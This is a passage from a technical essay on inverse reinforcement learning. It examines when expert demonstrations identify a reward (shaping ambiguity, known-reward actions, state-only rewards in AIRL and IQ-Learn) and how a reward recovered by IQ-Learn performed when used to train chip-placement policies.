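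Let the new environment have any transition probabilities, but the same states, actions, discount and entropy weight. The average reward for taking a in s is Q(s,a) − γE_new[V(s')]. A soft Q-function Q̃ for this reward must satisfy

Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE_new[V(s')] + γE_new[log Σ_a' exp Q̃(s',a')].

Setting Q̃ = Q makes the log-sum-exp equal to V(s'), so the last two terms cancel and the equation holds. The soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so Q is also the soft Q-function in the new environment, and the soft-optimal policy is still π_Q.

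CSIL's result applies here too, because the transition reward is log π_Q(a|s) plus shaping computed under the new transitions, and a policy is already soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities. Training a new learner this way therefore takes a full run of reinforcement learning to recover a policy that exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) gives immediately. The new policy will walk into the locked door 55% of the time if the old one does.

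The result depends on keeping the discount and entropy weight fixed. Changing the discount from γ to γ' gives the learner an extra reward of (γ' − γ)V(s'), and the expert's behavior does not determine V. Lowering the entropy weight sharpens the old policy, as in CSIL, but adds no information about which outcomes the expert wanted.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to a new environment. They suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished Q-function. A model that predicts the reward from s and a alone, trained on transitions from the original environment, would not automatically reproduce the old policy. But it would learn one of the shaped rewards in the table, and would transfer correctly only if f were constant wherever the dynamics changed.

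### What can identify the reward

Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert in one environment determine the reward only up to potential shaping, regardless of the algorithm or the number of demonstrations. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for economists' choice models, and to Cao and colleagues (2021), who stated it for entropy-regularized decision processes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that demonstrations from experts without entropy regularization leave the reward even more ambiguous.

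If the reward can depend on the next state, demonstrations also don't constrain it for transitions that never occur in the original environment. Going never leads back to A there, so any rule that assigns a reward to that transition, including Q(s,a) − γV(s'), is an assumption.

**A second environment** can supply the missing information. Suppose the same expert, with the same reward for each state and action, also acts behind the locked door and goes 73% of the time. The odds are e to 1, so the reward for going must exceed the reward for staying by 1. In the original environment, the possible rewards have a difference of 1 + ½(f(A) − f(B)), so f(A) must equal f(B). This leaves only a constant added to every reward. In general, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if

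f₁(s) − γE₁[f₁(s')] = f₂(s) − γE₂[f₂(s')] for every state and action

holds only when f₁ and f₂ are constant. An environment that differs only in places where f is constant would therefore be no help.

Changing the discount can also distinguish the rewards, without changing the dynamics. If the expert in the original two-state environment had γ = 0.9, the true reward would lead it to go 22% of the time, because the entropy bonuses from waiting would count for more. With rewards of 3 for going and 1 for staying, it would go only 0.1% of the time. A researcher could easily tell these cases apart, but only by knowing both discounts and assuming that the reward stayed the same. This is feasible for simulated experts but harder for people, because nobody sets their discount and their randomness may not follow the soft-optimal formula.

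**An action with a known reward** is the economists' usual solution. Suppose every state s has one such action, a_s, with reward r_A(s). Because Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + log π(a_s|s), the soft Bellman equation at that action becomes

V(s) = r_A(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s')], with s' drawn after taking a_s.

Everything here except V is known or observable, and a contraction argument shows that there is only one bounded solution. Then Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every other action, and the reward is Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. In the example, suppose we know that staying in A and staying in B both earn 0. Then V(B) = 0 and V(A) = 0.799 + 0.5V(A), so V(A) = 1.598. The Q-value for going is 1.598 − 0.598 = 1, and its reward is 1, which is correct.

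Kang recommends this approach and presents an estimator based on it, GLADIUS, from the author's own earlier work with colleagues. GLADIUS learns a Q-function by adding one term to the behavioral cloning loss:

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a_s] × {[r_A(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a)]² − γ²[V(s') − ζ(s,a)]²}.

The indicator 1[a = a_s] applies the second part only to the action with the known reward. A separate function ζ(s,a) predicts the average of V(s') by regression. Its squared error estimates the variance that random next states add to the squared Bellman error, so subtracting this estimate removes the bias that affects IQ-Learn's χ² penalty. The recovered reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). Cloning determines the differences between Q-values within each state, and the second part determines their level, which IQ-Learn leaves to its regularizer.

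Kang's note calls the known reward a normalization, because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true within one environment, but a wrong value causes errors in transfer. Suppose the true rewards are 3 for going and 1 for staying, and the analyst assumes staying earns 0. The method would recover a reward of 1 for going and fit the demonstrations perfectly. Behind the locked door, it would predict that the expert goes 73% of the time instead of the correct 88%. The expert must also sometimes take the action whose reward is assumed known, because otherwise log π(a_s|s) is infinite.

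### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine, tries to separate the reward from the shaping term without a known action. It gives each transition a score

F(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the transferable reward and h the shaping function. A classifier assigns the transition a probability of exp F/(exp F + π(a|s)) of coming from the expert. The learner's reward is the log-odds of that probability, F − log π(a|s). Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half, so F must equal log π(a|s). As Kang points out, this is only the expert's action probabilities again. Any information about the reward has to come from the form of F.

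That form is enough under strict conditions. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Write Δ for h − V. Setting the score equal to log π gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s').

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must be the same in every state the learner can reach from s in one step. If enough states share predecessors to link the whole environment, Δ is a constant c everywhere. Then g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c, so AIRL has found the true reward up to a constant.

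Each condition can fail. If every move on a chessboard goes to a neighboring square of the other color, Δ can take one value on white squares and another on black, so the relative reward of the two colors is undetermined. Adding an action that stays put removes the problem, because it links each square to its neighbors. When transitions are random, h(s') varies with the outcome but log π(a|s) does not, so the two generally can't be equal on every transition. Even if they agree on average, two actions can have different outcomes with the same average Δ. For example, one might lead to a state where Δ is 1, and the other to states where it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If g may also depend on the action, the full shaping ambiguity returns.

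The two-state example satisfies the conditions on the dynamics, but its true reward depends on the action. Only one reward that depends solely on the state explains the expert, up to an added constant. It gives 0 in A and 1 for each step in B. A method restricted to state-only rewards would select it, fit the demonstrations perfectly and predict a 50% chance of going when the door is locked. The correct answer is 73%, because the expert valued going itself. The 50% prediction would be correct if the expert had instead wanted to be in B, since going no longer achieves anything once the door is locked. Restricting the reward to states therefore assumes that the expert cares only about which state it is in. This is plausible when the aim is to reach a destination, but less so when actions have their own costs, such as fuel.

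Garg and colleagues designed the version of IQ-Learn that does without the expert's actions to recover state-only rewards. Its objective is

max over Q of E_s∼ρ_E E_a∼π[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where π is the soft-optimal policy for Q, held fixed when computing the gradient. For a fixed policy, the best reward now satisfies φ'(r) = ρ(s)π(a|s)/(ρ_E(s)π(a|s)). The action probabilities cancel, which leaves the ratio of state visits ρ(s)/ρ_E(s), so the reward is the same for every action. Garg's group also proves that an idealized version never moves further from the expert, measured by the divergence between state visits minus the learner's entropy. The proof requires a non-decreasing φ and a complete solution to each intermediate problem, whereas the practical algorithm updates the policy after every gradient step.

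In a maze where a point has to reach a target, the recovered rewards were high on all sides of the target, as one would expect if they don't depend on direction. The other results are imitation scores. With one demonstration, the learner scored 452 on pole balancing and 20 on the lunar lander, and with ten it scored 485 and 220. These scores show that the learner can often imitate without seeing actions, but they don't test whether the reward matches the true one or works in another environment.

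Even if Q implies a state-only reward in the original environment, recomputing Q(s,a) − γV(s') on new transitions would still give back the old policy, because the proof above applies to every Q-function. To benefit from the state-only restriction, one has to save the reward as a function of the state before changing the environment.

### A recovered reward for chip placement

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses a reward recovered by IQ-Learn to train policies that place macros, the large blocks such as memory, on a chip. Existing learners mostly try to minimize wire length, but human designers also care about qualities that are hard to express as a formula. The researchers collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip design from each of two benchmarks. They assumed an order of placement, which turns each finished layout into a sequence of states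 and actions, and trained IQ-Learn on the sequences. They then used Q(s,a) − γV(s') as the reward for new policies, including policies for designs that were not in the reward model's training data.

For comparison, they trained a second reward model on preferences, treating the expert's position for each macro as better than a random legal one. To check both models, they measured how often each assigned the expert's position a higher reward than every position in a set of randomly chosen alternatives.

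| Design | Random model | Wiring-length reward | IQ-Learn reward | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133, used in training | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1, used in training | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136, new but similar | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18, new and different | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The preference model was nearly perfect on familiar designs but no better than random on the most different one, where IQ-Learn's reward kept some of its accuracy. The measure favors the preference model on familiar designs because that model's training loss compares the same kinds of positions. It is also an imperfect test of IQ-Learn, because even with a perfect Q-function, the expert's action may not have the highest immediate reward. In the two-state example with f(B) = 2, both actions earn 0.

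The policies trained on these rewards give more useful evidence. On seven unseen designs from the second benchmark, the IQ-Learn version had the best average rank among five methods on five of six measures, including wiring length, congestion and number of timing violations, and ranked third on the sixth, the size of the worst timing violation. Its wiring was about 9% shorter on average than MaskPlace's, a learner with the same network and training procedure but a reward based directly on wiring length. On five unseen designs from the first benchmark, it ranked best on four of five measures, but an established analytical program produced shorter wiring.

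These results show that an implied reward can be useful beyond the chip designs it was learned from. The new designs test how well the Q-network generalizes to unfamiliar states. They don't test the kind of change in dynamics that caused errors in the two-state example, because on every chip a macro goes where the action puts it.

The proof about transition rewards implies that, with the same discount and entropy weight, the best policy for this reward on a new chip would be the soft-optimal policy that IQ-Learn's Q-function already defines. The researchers trained their policies with a different algorithm, PPO, which need not use the same entropy weight, so further training could have concentrated on the layouts to which this soft-optimal policy gives the highest probability. They did not run the IQ-Learn policy directly on the unseen designs, which would show how much of the improvement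 came from training on the recovered reward and how much was already present in the Q-function.
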